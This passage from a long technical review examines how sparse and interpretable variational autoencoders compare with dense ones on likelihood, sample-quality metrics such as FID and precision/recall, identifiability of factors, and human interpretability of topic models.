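| oi-VAE | 212.1 (2.6) | 0.51 | 260.6 (1.2) |

The sparse VAE does better than the ordinary VAE by 5.0 nats on MovieLens and 7.6 on PeerRead, or about 3% on each. Both differences are more than twice the spread between splits. The five splits share much of their data, so they aren't independent experiments, but these results give no sign that the sparse VAE reconstructs the data worse.

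With the walking data, a model's noise variance could shrink towards zero and produce a score in the millions. This can't happen with the ratings and words, because those models predict probabilities that sum to 1 across the films or words and have no noise variance.

The scores are probably still reconstruction scores. Moran and colleagues summarise the result as a smaller reconstruction error, and they describe no estimator of the full likelihood, such as importance weighting. They also report a score for NMF, which has no prior over its factors and so lacks the kind of likelihood a VAE has. If so, the scores leave out the KL term, and the sparse VAE could lead simply because its factors carry more information. The Recall@5 of 0.98 would be remarkable, but less so if the encoder had seen the films it had to rank.

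Different measures can also rank the models differently. Variational sparse coding has a better negative log-likelihood than NMF on MovieLens but a worse recall.

The dense baseline might have done better with more tuning. The β-VAE results are for the best of five values of β from 2 to 16. Of these, β = 2 did best, and the ordinary VAE (β = 1) did better still. That trend makes values below 1 worth trying, especially since Bozkurt and colleagues got their best likelihoods at β = 0.1 in some image models.

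In the version published in 2022, Moran and colleagues added a test with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 MovieLens users and either 300 or 1,000 films. They report that the sparse VAE generally did as well as the ordinary VAE or better. If its advantage came mainly from reduced overfitting, one would expect it to be largest with few users, but they don't claim that it was.

The sparse VAE takes much more computation than the ordinary VAE because it runs its network once for every feature at each training step. With 100,000 users and 1,000 films, it was about 100 times slower. In the same computing time, a researcher could have trained about 100 ordinary VAEs and kept the one with the best validation score.

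### oi-VAE without natural groups

oi-VAE is 36 nats behind the ordinary VAE on MovieLens and 8 behind on PeerRead. If we took these figures at face value, they would contradict the claim that its interpretability has little or no cost.

But Ainsworth and colleagues designed oi-VAE for variables with a natural grouping, and Moran and colleagues don't say how they grouped the films or words. If each film was its own group, the model needed 300 separate decoders and couldn't use what it learned about one film's response to predict another's. If all the films formed one group, the penalty could only connect a factor to every film or to none, and the decoder wouldn't be sparse. Grouping films by genre would have been closer to the intended use.

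The tuning was also uneven. The sparse VAE's settings for λ₀ and λ₁ are 10 and 1 on MovieLens but 5 and 0.001 on PeerRead. oi-VAE's penalty strength is 1 in every experiment, although the best strength should depend on the number of features and the size of the dataset. The appendix doesn't explain how these values were chosen.

On MovieLens, oi-VAE is 13.5 nats worse than NMF, a purely linear method. Such a poor result from a neural network suggests an unsuitable grouping, penalty or training schedule more than an unavoidable effect of sparse links. The experiment shows that oi-VAE can perform badly on ungrouped data with fixed settings, but it is weak evidence about how well a properly tuned oi-VAE would do on data with real groups.

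Ainsworth and colleagues ran both their own oi-VAE and the VAE they compared it with, and Moran and colleagues ran both their own sparse VAE and the competing oi-VAE. Either group may have tuned its own model more carefully than the competing one. The comparison would be more convincing if the developers of each method chose its settings, using the same validation data and computing time, and someone else scored the results.

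### Topics that stop occurring together

A sparse decoder might work better than a dense one when the correlations between factors change. If many machine learning papers in the training data also discuss genomics, a dense model could merge the two topics into one factor. A sparse model that kept the topics separate should be less affected by new papers that cover only one of them.

To test this, Moran and colleagues fitted a topic model with 20 topics to the PeerRead abstracts. A topic model represents each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of word probabilities. They then generated artificial word counts from it. For the training data, they replaced ten of the topics' proportions with noisy copies of the other ten, so that topics occurred in pairs. The test data kept the original proportions. These are the negative log-likelihoods at three levels of difference between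 training and test data:

| Model | Large difference | Medium | Small |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse VAE | 52.4 | 49.2 | 48.6 |
| VAE | 54.6 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| Variational sparse coding | 58.7 | 56.1 | 55.4 |
| oi-VAE | 65.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 |

The sparse VAE has the best score on all three datasets, and Moran and colleagues conclude that it generalizes better when the factors have a different distribution. But its lead over the ordinary VAE is 2.2 nats for the small difference between training and test, 3.1 for the medium one and 2.2 for the large one. Both models get worse by 3.8 nats from the smallest difference to the largest, so the change in correlations doesn't seem to hurt the sparse VAE any less. Its lead could be the same general advantage that it had on the real abstracts. A dataset with no difference between training and test would have helped to check this.

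### Cell types and lists of films

Moran and colleagues tested the models on counts of RNA molecules for 558 genes in 3,005 cells from the mouse cortex. They trained each model without cell-type labels, then used its factors to predict each cell's type. The sparse VAE's factors gave an accuracy of 0.95 on held-out cells, compared with 0.94 for the VAE, 0.91 for NMF, 0.89 for variational sparse coding and 0.80 for oi-VAE.

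The sparse VAE and the VAE differ by 0.01, which is less than the VAE's standard deviation of 0.016, so the two are about equally good here. This is also a test of how much information the factors contain about cell type. The paper reports no likelihood for the cells, and a model could separate cell types well while predicting most genes poorly.

As evidence of interpretability, the paper lists the features with the largest mask weights for three factors in each of the other real datasets. On MovieLens, one factor's list is easy to recognise as science fiction (*The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *Aliens*) and another's as children's animation (*A Bug's Life*, *Monsters, Inc.* and two *Toy Story* films). The third list has three *Star Wars* entries and the first Indiana Jones film, which the paper describes as science fiction blockbusters from the 1980s. The group looks sensible,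 but the label doesn't quite fit, because Indiana Jones isn't science fiction and the first *Star Wars* film came out in 1977.

The PeerRead lists are less clear. One contains "task", "policy", "planning", "heuristic" and "decision", which suggests reinforcement learning. Another contains "given", "network", "method", "bayesian" and "neural", two of which could appear in almost any paper. The models had 30 factors for films and 20 for abstracts, and most aren't shown.

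NMF produced lists about as readable as the sparse VAE's, including one with "word", "representation", "vector", "embeddings" and "semantic". Moran and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the sparse VAE keeps the interpretability of NMF while predicting better. The prediction scores support the claim that it predicts better, but the evidence that it is as interpretable is a few selected lists from each method.

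### Making the code sparse instead

Variational sparse coding lets a factor affect every feature but switches most factors off for any one example. It gives each factor a spike-and-slab distribution, which *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* (2020) defines as a mixture of a standard normal distribution and another so narrow that it is effectively fixed at zero. For each example, the encoder returns a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a probability γ that the factor is active. If the prior probability is α, the KL term for one factor in the simplest version is

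γ · ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) + γ ln(γ/α) + (1 − γ) ln( (1 − γ)/(1 − α) )

With α = 0.01, switching a factor on with certainty adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL penalty, even if the factor carries no further information. A factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds about 0.8 nats in an ordinary VAE but 5.4 here. Leaving it off adds only 0.01 nats.

Moran and colleagues set α to 0.01 for every dataset. If this is the prior probability in the formula, an average of only 0.3 of the model's 30 MovieLens factors are active per user under the prior. Such a strong penalty could easily explain why the model scored 16 nats worse than the ordinary VAE. On PeerRead the two scored almost the same, at 252.9 and 252.6. In the simulation, the model's squared error was too large to fit on the plot, which they attribute to the true factors not being sparse. Both simulated factors are active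 in nearly every example, so a prior that favors setting most factors to zero does not match the data.

How much performance a sparse code loses therefore depends on the data and on α, and testing one value of α can't show how much it has to lose. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) argues that sparse codes make it easier to identify which factors control specific features, but this benefit is limited without a sparse decoder.

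*Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds on the idea, using spike-and-slab factors with the same prior probability for every factor and every example. It repeats the claim that such models usually give more interpretable and disentangled factors. Neither that property nor a good score on an inverse problem (recovering a hidden signal from indirect measurements) would show that the model generates data as well as a dense one.

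### Linear decoders for gene activity

In biology, one common way to make a VAE interpretable is to simplify its decoder. *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders* (Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues, 2020) modifies scVI, a VAE for counts of RNA molecules in single cells, by keeping its neural encoder and replacing the neural decoder with a table of weights. Raising factor d by one unit then changes the expected level of gene g by the weight w_gd, whatever the values of the other factors.

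*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes principal component analysis as an autoencoder with a linear encoder and a linear decoder. The linearly decoded VAE is a compromise in which only the decoder is linear. Linearity is a different restriction from sparsity, since every factor can still have a weight for every gene.

Svensson and colleagues tested four versions of their method on 125,775 cells from 411 mouse embryos, and all four had a higher reconstruction error than the ordinary VAE. Their abstract says the method gives interpretability "without sacrificing much accuracy", and the main text says the restricted decoder increases the error. They show the size of the increase only in a plot and set no limit on how large an increase would be acceptable. The review *Interpretable generative deep learning* also describes a trade-off between fit and interpretability.

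Comparing the four versions also suggests a trade-off between interpretability and reconstruction accuracy. Two use a prior that requires each cell's factors to be positive and sum to 1, so each cell is represented as a mixture of typical cells. Svensson and colleagues find these factors easier to interpret, but the reconstruction error is higher than with the normal prior.

The factors correspond to some known biology. Factors 2 and 17 together separate three cell types, and factor 17 varies with the genes for beta globin, a component of red blood cells. But the rotation problem applies here too because the prior is normal, so the factors' exact directions may depend on the encoder or on how training went, even though the link from each factor to each gene is easy to read.

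One would expect a restrictive decoder trained on so many cells to fit less well. The sparse VAE avoids that restriction by keeping a neural decoder, but it takes much more computation. Svensson and colleagues report that their model needs less than an hour on a consumer graphics card for almost two million cells.

*siVAE* also tries to avoid the linear restriction, by learning a representation of each gene as well as each cell and combining them with a neural network. The paper calls it strictly more expressive than linearly decoded VAEs. It claims only that siVAE beats each of the other interpretable methods on at least one of speed, accuracy in representing cells and accuracy in interpreting that representation. A method could meet that standard and still fit the data worse than an ordinary VAE.

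## How is the quality of generated samples tested?

Likelihood and reconstruction scores measure how well a model accounts for real data. To test generation, researchers have the model produce new examples and compare them with real ones. Researchers commonly generate the new examples in one of three ways, and a model can do well with one and badly with another.

### Three ways to generate an example

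- **Draw the factors from the prior.** The decoder turns a draw from N(0, I) into an unconditional sample. No real example is involved, so this tests whether the decoder works everywhere the prior is likely to send it.
- **Perturb the encoding of a real example.** The encoder takes a complete pose, and the decoder turns several draws from q(z|x) into variations on that pose. This tests whether the decoder works close to the encodings of real poses.
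- **Generate missing parts from observed parts.** The model receives, say, the arms x_o and has to generate the legs x_m from p(x_m|x_o) = ∫ p(x_m|z) p(z|x_o) dz. This tests whether the model has learned how the parts of a pose depend on each other.

The oi-VAE's conditional samples of walking were decoded from perturbed encodings of real poses, which is a weak test because the encoder receives the whole pose. In the model with a separate factor for each of the 29 joints, the encoder can record every joint and the decoder can reproduce each one with a little variation, so the perturbed poses all look realistic. But if the same model receives only the arms, it generates legs at random, because its leg factors keep their prior distribution.

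### Encodings that leave gaps in the prior

As the walking results suggested, a VAE can reconstruct well and still produce bad unconditional samples, because the prior can supply factors that the decoder rarely received in training. The encoder's distribution, averaged over all the training examples, is called the aggregate posterior:

q(z) = (1/N) Σ q(z|xᵢ)

*Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the term "hole problem" for a mismatch between q(z) and the prior, because some regions are likely under the prior but contain hardly any encodings.

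Suppose half the training poses have the left leg forward and half the right, and a single factor represents which leg is forward. The encoder maps one kind of pose to a mean of −1 and the other to a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The decoder can then reconstruct both perfectly. But only 29% of draws from the prior fall within 0.3 of −1 or 1. The other 71% fall where the decoder had almost no training, so it can produce impossible poses there.

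The KL term penalizes such gaps only mildly. In this example it averages 2.3 nats per pose. The formula that Bozkurt and colleagues used splits this into 0.7 nats of information about which leg is forward and a penalty of 1.6 nats for the mismatch.

*Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (Bauer and Mnih, 2018) measured the effect in a trained model of handwritten digits. Bauer and Mnih left the encoder and decoder unchanged and trained a small network to accept or reject draws from the prior, so that the accepted draws resembled the encodings. The KL term fell from 25.8 to 24.1 nats, and the reconstruction error stayed at 63.2. When they ranked 10,000 draws by the network's acceptance probability, the images from the highest-ranked draws had almost no visible flaws, and those from the lowest-ranked looked poor. The network would reject most of the poor ones, although it improved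 the ELBO by only 1.7 nats.

More training won't necessarily close the gaps. *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) shows that the mismatch can occur even at the best possible value of the VAE's training objective. However, *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) found that ordinary VAEs trained on text had no holes until researchers applied methods that stop a VAE from ignoring its factors.

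A filter like Bauer and Mnih's would help explain differences between sparse and dense models. The dense VAE in the oi-VAE paper produced some unnatural walks. If filtering removed them, the decoder was adequate and the problem was a mismatch between the prior and the encodings. Otherwise, the problem was the decoder. The filter has to stay simple, because a prior that exactly matches the aggregate posterior tends to memorize the training set.

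### Good likelihood with bad samples, and the reverse

The link between likelihood and samples is loose in every kind of generative model, not only in VAEs. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, describe a model that uses a good distribution p for 1% of its samples and noise q for the other 99%. Its log-likelihood for any example x satisfies

log( 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x) ) ≥ log p(x) − ln 100

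The mixture therefore loses at most 4.6 nats per example compared with the good model, even though 99% of its samples are noise. Scores on small colour photographs can differ by thousands of nats between models, so nobody would notice this loss. A VAE whose useful encodings occupy 1% of the prior's probability is a mixture of this kind.

A difference of 4.6 nats is easier to notice with only 59 joint angles, but it is still less than the 6 nats by which the VAE beat the oi-VAE on the ordinary walk after ten training walks. A model that was 4.6 nats worse would also pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 nats, as would a model that produces one good pose for every 22,000 bad ones.

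For the converse case, Theis and colleagues use a model that replays its N training examples with a little noise:

q(x) = (1/N) Σ N(x; xᵢ, ε²I)

Suppose the memorizing model stores the 3,791 training frames with ε = 0.001, and each angle of a new pose differs by 0.02 from the closest stored frame. The model then gives the new pose a log-likelihood of about −11,450 nats. A mixture of 99% this model and 1% a good one generates samples that look real almost every time, and its log-likelihood is again at most 4.6 nats below the good model's. Realistic samples can therefore come from a model that contributes almost nothing to the likelihood.

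These constructions show that likelihood and sample quality can disagree, but not how often they do. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which models with better likelihoods also produced image patches that people more often mistook for real ones. However, the patches were small, and all the models were trained to maximize likelihood. A sparse and a dense VAE also share a training objective, so the one with the better likelihood may often produce better samples too, but a claim about sample quality still has to be tested separately.

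Bad unconditional samples also matter less for some uses than for others. If the 1% mixture has to complete a partly observed pose x_o, the probability that it uses the good model is

p(x_o) / ( p(x_o) + 99 q(x_o) )

If the observed joints are 20 nats more probable under the good model than under the noise, fewer than one completion in a million comes from the noise. Someone could therefore use this model to fill in missing markers, but not to generate new walks for animation.

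### Completing poses and faces

factVAE can work with groups of joints missing, so it is suitable for a real completion test. During training, Ainsworth and colleagues removed groups at random, so that the model learned to predict one group from another.

They gave the model only the back and head of a walking pose and had it generate the arms and legs. They report that the reconstructed poses were very accurate even though the back and head moved only subtly. A penalty that was too strong could have done harm here, because the model can infer the legs from the back and head only through a factor linked to both.

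The evidence is a figure showing a few poses. There is no error measure, no comparison with the unpenalized version and no explanation of how the examples were chosen.

The test on faces is better documented. The dataset has 114 people and up to seven views of each, five at different angles and two smiling. Ainsworth and colleagues trained the model on the first 100 people and reconstructed each view from the others. They show the first people in each set and say that "no cherry picking was performed". The reconstructions of people outside the training set kept some recognizable features. Several people in the training set had no photograph of a smile with teeth, and the model generated noisy but recognizable versions of this view. Ainsworth and colleagues didn't test a dense baseline on the faces, so the results show that the sparse model can complete a missing view, but not that it does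 so as well as a dense one.

A single completion also can't show whether the model's uncertainty is accurate. Suppose a certain position of the back is equally common with either leg forward. The average of the two correct poses has both legs in the middle, which may be wrong. A model that generates each leg-forward pose half the time would be better, even though its squared error is larger. One way to test the model's uncertainty is to hide the legs in many held-out frames and check whether its 90% intervals contain the real angles about 90% of the time.

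Likelihood can measure the same ability:

log p(x_m|x_o) = log p(x_o, x_m) − log p(x_o)

The score for the legs given the arms is the score for the whole pose minus the score for the arms alone. An ordinary VAE's encoder needs all 59 angles, but annealed importance sampling can estimate both scores without an encoder, because the noise in each angle is independent, so missing angles drop out of p(x|z). Researchers could therefore score a sparse model and a dense one on the same completions.

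### Fréchet distance

The usual numerical score for unconditional samples is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), where lower is better. The computer passes real and generated images through a network that was trained to classify photographs, called Inception, and records its internal activations. It then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the real (r) and generated (g) activations:

‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

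For a single measurement, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose a hip angle is always −1 or 1, with equal frequency, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would be at a Fréchet distance of zero, although most of them would lie between −1 and 1, where the hip angle never is.

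Poses and gene counts have no standard network equivalent to Inception. Lesort, Stoian and colleagues (2018), in *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones*, adapted FID to simple images by training their own classifier and using one of its middle layers. This works for comparing models within one paper, but scores from different networks can't be compared. One could also calculate the distance directly from the 59 angles, but this requires estimating 59 means and 1,770 variances and covariances, which takes far more data than one short recording provides.

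Estimates from few examples are also too high on average. Two sets of 100 draws from the same normal distribution, with variance 1, have an average Fréchet distance of about 0.03 instead of 0, and the excess grows with the number of measurements per example. Kernel Inception distance, which compares average similarities within and between the two sets, is unbiased, though estimates from small samples can still be very noisy. *Random-Bridges as Stochastic Transports for Generative Models* (2025) used Kernel Inception distance to check an FID comparison, and the two measures ranked the models identically.

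### Precision, recall and their critics

FID also doesn't distinguish between a model that produces unrealistic examples and one that leaves out part of the data. Precision and recall measure these two faults separately. Precision is the share of generated examples that fall in the region occupied by real data, and recall is the share of real examples that fall in the region occupied by generated data. For example, a model that generates the same realistic pose every time has high precision but low recall. To estimate each region, the computer draws a ball around each example that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour, then combines the balls.

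Measuring precision and recall separately can show why one generator has a better FID than another. In *Random-Bridges as Stochastic Transports for Generative Models*, two generators had similar precision (0.606 and 0.617), but the first had higher recall (0.530 versus 0.490), so its better FID came mostly from covering more of the data.

A newer pair of measures, density and coverage, replaces the yes-or-no question with counts. Density is the average number of real balls that contain each generated example, divided by k, and coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated example. Density can exceed 1, so it isn't a proportion. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) gives an example where precision is 1 and density is 1.25. Coverage ignores how often a model generates each kind of example. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation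 with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) explains that a few generated examples in a crowded region can cover many real balls, and adding more may not change the score. *CADMA* (2026) similarly argues that recall measures can give high scores to models that cover the data poorly.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures on artificial data where the right behaviour was known. Every measure failed many of the tests. Three of the failures bear directly on sparse models of poses:

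- **One wrong variable.** No measure reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when many others matched. A pose with 58 believable angles and one impossible knee is this kind of case.
- **Filled gaps.** None of the six diversity measures behaved correctly when a single wide cluster replaced two separate ones, though all six fidelity measures did. A VAE that fills the space between left-leg and right-leg poses makes the same mistake.
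- **Dataset size.** All the measures depended on the number of examples, many of them even at around 10,000.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, though they accept that an imperfect measure can be useful if its users know which faults it misses. Comparing a sparse model with a dense one avoids the need for an absolute judgment, but only if both use the same real examples and generate the same number of samples. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) still treats high precision and recall, together with a competitive FID, as evidence of realistic and varied samples. Agreement between several measures is reassuring, but less so when they all depend on distances in the same network's activations.

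### Classifiers that tell real from generated

A two-sample test trains a classifier to distinguish real from generated examples and then tests it on new ones. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on average. A classifier can learn to use only the knee, which the measures based on distance can't do.

With 100 real and 100 generated test poses, a classifier's accuracy has to exceed about 56% to be good evidence that the two sets differ. A lower score doesn't prove that the samples are realistic, because the classifier may have been weak or had too few examples. Comparing the accuracy for sparse and dense samples is more useful than testing each against 50%. Lesort and colleagues point out that small visual flaws can make generated images too easy to identify, even if the images are otherwise good.

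One proposed test is to train a classifier on labelled generated images and test it on real ones. If the generator leaves out some kinds of shoe, the classifier will probably misclassify real shoes of those kinds. On pictures of clothing, a classifier trained on real images averaged 86.59% accuracy. Over eight training runs, the average was 80.75% with images from the VAE and 67.75% with images from a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN's average was lower because some of its runs failed. Its best run reached 84.43%, compared with 81.85% for the VAE's best, so reporting only the best runs would have reversed the ranking.

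### Checks for copying, human ratings and anatomy

A precision score doesn't show whether a generated pose is new or copied from the training set, so researchers often show each generated example next to its nearest neighbour in that set. Theis and colleagues showed that this check is unreliable by cropping training photographs and moving the crop by a few pixels. A barely visible shift of two pixels was enough to give some images a different nearest neighbour, so a model that stored slightly shifted copies would pass the check.

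A stronger version checks whether generated poses lie much closer to the training set than held-out real poses do. If so, the model is probably copying. The held-out poses have to come from recordings that aren't in the training set.

People can notice faults that a distance measure misses. In a blinded test, raters see real, sparse-model and dense-model poses in random order without knowing which is which. According to Borji, researchers ask people either to identify real images, sometimes after seeing them for only a tenth of a second, or to rank images from several models. He warns that such tests can favour a model that has memorized its training data or covers only part of it.

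A blinded repeat of the oi-VAE comparison, with the same 100 samples per model, would take an afternoon, but its precision would be limited. If raters found no implausible poses in a model's 100 samples, the true rate of implausible poses could still be about 3%.

Some generated data can be checked against existing knowledge. Anatomists know the limits of each joint, so software can count the generated poses in which a knee bends backwards or a head turns too far. This test finds single impossible angles that precision and recall miss. But some anatomically possible poses don't occur in walking, so the software should also check combinations of joint angles, such as whether both thighs are far forward at once.

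*On Incorporating Inductive Biases into VAEs* (Miao, Mathieu and colleagues, 2021) used a similar check on images of the digits 0 and 1. A trained classifier was unsure about 0.2% of the real digits and 2.5% of those from a VAE with one factor, some of which looked like a mixture of 0 and 1. A VAE with a more flexible encoder had a better FID than the ordinary VAE when both generated all ten digits (35.0 against 42.0), yet 16.2% of its zeros and ones were ambiguous. The two tests used different settings, but a good FID doesn't rule out samples that fall between categories.

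With only one or two test recordings, anatomical limits and blinded ratings are the most practical tests. Checking anatomical limits requires no test recordings, and blinded ratings require only a few real poses for comparison. Nearest-neighbour checks mainly use the training set. Two-sample tests can work if the generated and real samples differ greatly. Fréchet distance, precision and recall require many more examples, and successive frames from one walk can't supply them.

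### Sparsity and sample quality in the InteL-VAE

Miao and colleagues used FID to test whether a sparse code makes samples worse. They argue that simply giving a VAE a sparse prior often fails because the prior influences the encoder only through the KL term. The encodings then don't match the prior, which leads to bad samples, just as the gaps described earlier do.

Their InteL-VAE keeps the normal prior but adds a step before the decoder:

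y ~ N(0, I), z = y ⊙ s(y)

The small network s returns a number between 0 and 1 for each factor, so it can switch factors off. Real encodings and draws from the prior both pass through this step, so they become sparse in the same way. An extra training term, with weight γ, pushes s to switch off more factors for each example, and different factors for different examples. The decoder can remain fully dense.

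They measured sparsity with the Hoyer score, computed after dividing each factor by its standard deviation over the data:

( √D − ‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ ) / ( √D − 1 )

D is the number of factors, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖z‖₂ is the length of z. With four factors, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. These are the results on photographs of celebrities' faces, with standard deviations in brackets:

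| Model | FID | Hoyer score |
|---|---:|---:|
| VAE | 68.6 (1.1) | 0.22 |
| VAE with a more flexible encoder | 66.3 (0.4) | 0.22 |
| InteL-VAE, γ = 30 | 64.9 (0.4) | 0.25 |
| InteL-VAE, γ = 70 | 68.0 (0.6) | 0.46 |
| Variational sparse coding, α = 0.01 | 328 (10.1) | 0.25 |
| Variational sparse coding, α = 0.2 | 337 (8.1) | 0.28 |

At γ = 70, the InteL-VAE's code is much sparser than the VAE's and its FID is about the same. If each figure is an average over ten runs, as in the paper's test on digits, the results rule out FID worsening by more than about 0.1 points, which is fairly strong evidence that this degree of sparsity didn't harm it. The best FID comes at γ = 30, where the code is hardly sparser than the VAE's. The VAE's sparsity score is 0.22, roughly what dense, normally distributed factors would score. The extra network may therefore account for much of the improvement. The table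 doesn't include an InteL-VAE with γ = 0, which would have shown how much.

The results for variational sparse coding are too poor for a fair comparison. Its official code crashed within a few training steps on the faces, so Miao and colleagues used someone else's reimplementation. On pictures of clothing, the InteL-VAE had a better FID than the VAE only when γ was below 3, so the sparsest codes came with worse samples.

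They also tested whether the factors help a classifier learn from few labels. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to identify the item of clothing from the factors, and varied the number of labelled examples. The InteL-VAE's factors usually gave the best accuracy, especially with few labels, though the paper shows this only in a plot. They chose a random forest because it suits sparse features, and limited each tree to four decisions in a row. The advantage might have been smaller with a classifier that combines many factors at once.

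For faces, the reported accuracies are for another version of the InteL-VAE, which arranges its factors in a hierarchy instead of making them sparse. With 50 labelled faces, a linear classifier averaged 81.7% over 40 attributes, compared with 79.1% for the best of five sizes of VAE. With 10,000 labelled faces, the averages were 85.7% and 85.5%. As in the earlier studies of this kind, only the labels were scarce, so neither test shows that an InteL-VAE generates better samples after training on a small dataset.

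## Do models with better held-out likelihood have more interpretable factors?

The rotated knees example showed that two models can have identical likelihoods and samples even if only one has factors that people can understand. That example had a linear decoder, but the same can happen with any decoder.

### Undoing a rotation inside the decoder

Suppose z₁ controls the length of a walker's stride, z₂ controls how far the walker crouches, and a neural decoder f turns the two into a pose. Both factors have the usual normal prior. If we rotate them by 45 degrees into u₁ and u₂, as with the knees, a second decoder g can undo the rotation before it does anything else:

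g(u₁, u₂) = f( (u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₁ − u₂)/√2 )

A long stride with an average crouch, z = (1, 0), becomes u = (0.71, 0.71). The prior density depends only on the sum of the squared factors, which is 1 for both z and u, and g produces the same pose from u as f does from z. This holds for every setting of the factors, so the two models give every pose the same probability. But raising u₁ by 1 raises both the stride factor and the crouch factor by 0.71, so neither new factor has a simple description.

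The rotated decoder is no more complicated than the original. A neural decoder usually starts by multiplying the factors by a matrix of weights, and the rotated version only needs different numbers in that matrix. A penalty on squared weights doesn't favor either version, because a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

A group lasso can distinguish them. Suppose one factor drives only the arms and another only the legs, each through a column of weights of length 1. The lengths add up to 2. After the rotation, each factor drives both the arms and the legs, so there are four columns of length 0.71, which add up to 2.83. The penalty is therefore lower for the readable version.

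### A general impossibility result

A normal prior looks the same from every angle, so one might hope that a different prior would solve the problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, proves that this isn't enough. For any two or more independent factors that have a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions h such that h(z) has the same distribution as z, yet

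∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere

Every new factor then changes when any old one does.

For two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such function converts each factor to the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts the results back to percentiles. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82). The new factors are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a decoder that first reverses the three steps generates the same data as before.

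A learning method that uses only the data can't determine which of the two models produced them. If it recovers the factors of one model, it must mix the factors of the other.

The theorem allows any decoder function, and restricting the decoder can change the result. Independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, can recover independent factors when the decoder is linear and the factors aren't normal. The construction above fails with a linear decoder because it can't reverse the percentile steps. According to a summary of earlier results in *DSReg* (2026), sparse links can make normal factors recoverable when the decoder is linear. *DSReg* itself uses sparsity to resolve an unknown rotation without training a decoder or computing a likelihood.

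*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) studies another restriction, that small changes in different factors move the data in perpendicular directions. If the factors are also independent, they are determined up to a rotation and a shift, as in the linear case. This could explain why VAEs often separate factors on artificial datasets, but the usual normal prior can't rule out the remaining rotation. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for an earlier observation that an absolute-value penalty on the decoder's derivatives helps VAEs settle on one rotation. The sparse VAE's anchor features are another way to identify factors.

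In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues later stressed that their theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that training may naturally favour the separated solution. But a structural assumption helps only if it is true of the data. If walking depends on a few factors that each move the whole body, a sparse decoder may consistently find local factors that don't correspond to them. Even if a model identifies the true factors, people may not understand them, as in Whitney's share-price example.

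### Choosing among 12,600 models by fit

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether measures of fit can pick out disentangled models. They trained 12,600 models, using six kinds of VAE at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven image datasets. The true factors of these images are known, so they computed six disentanglement scores for each model and compared them with scores that need no labels, including the reconstruction error and the ELBO. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, and concluded that choosing models this way was unlikely to work.

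The training objective explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores on average, and the objective and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. Even with the best objective and penalty, a researcher would still have to tell good runs from bad ones, and the ELBO isn't a reliable way to do that.

Settings chosen by their disentanglement score on one dataset helped little on another. When reused with a new seed on the same dataset, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in 80.7% of trials. On a different dataset this fell to 59.3%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

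The ELBO is an imperfect substitute for likelihood here, and a disentanglement score doesn't show whether people can understand the factors.

### Finding the intruder

Topic models allow a more direct test, because a topic is a list of words that anyone can judge. A topic model gives word w in document d the probability

p(w|d) = Σ θ_dk β_kw

where θ_dk is the share of topic k in the document and β_kw is the probability of the word in that topic. If an article is 70% about film and 30% about business, and "studio" has a probability of 0.01 in the film topic and 0.002 in the business topic, the article's probability for "studio" is 0.0076.

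Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, compared three models that differ in how they treat the shares:

- **Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI)** fits the shares of each document as free parameters, so it has no prior from which to generate a new document.
- **Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA)** draws the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes them nearly independent.
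- **The correlated topic model (CTM)** draws one normal value per topic, exponentiates the values and rescales them to add up to 1. The normal values can be correlated, so the model can learn that articles about elections often discuss taxes too.

They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, which gave 18 fitted models. They removed very common words, words found in fewer than five documents, and proper nouns, because the human judges in early trials had needed too much general knowledge when names were included. They held out 20% of the documents in each collection for testing.

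The table gives the average log-likelihood per word on the held-out documents (higher is better), followed by the average rank the model gave to the words that actually appeared (lower is better).

| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.321 / 784 | −7.334 / 789 | −7.338 / 796 |
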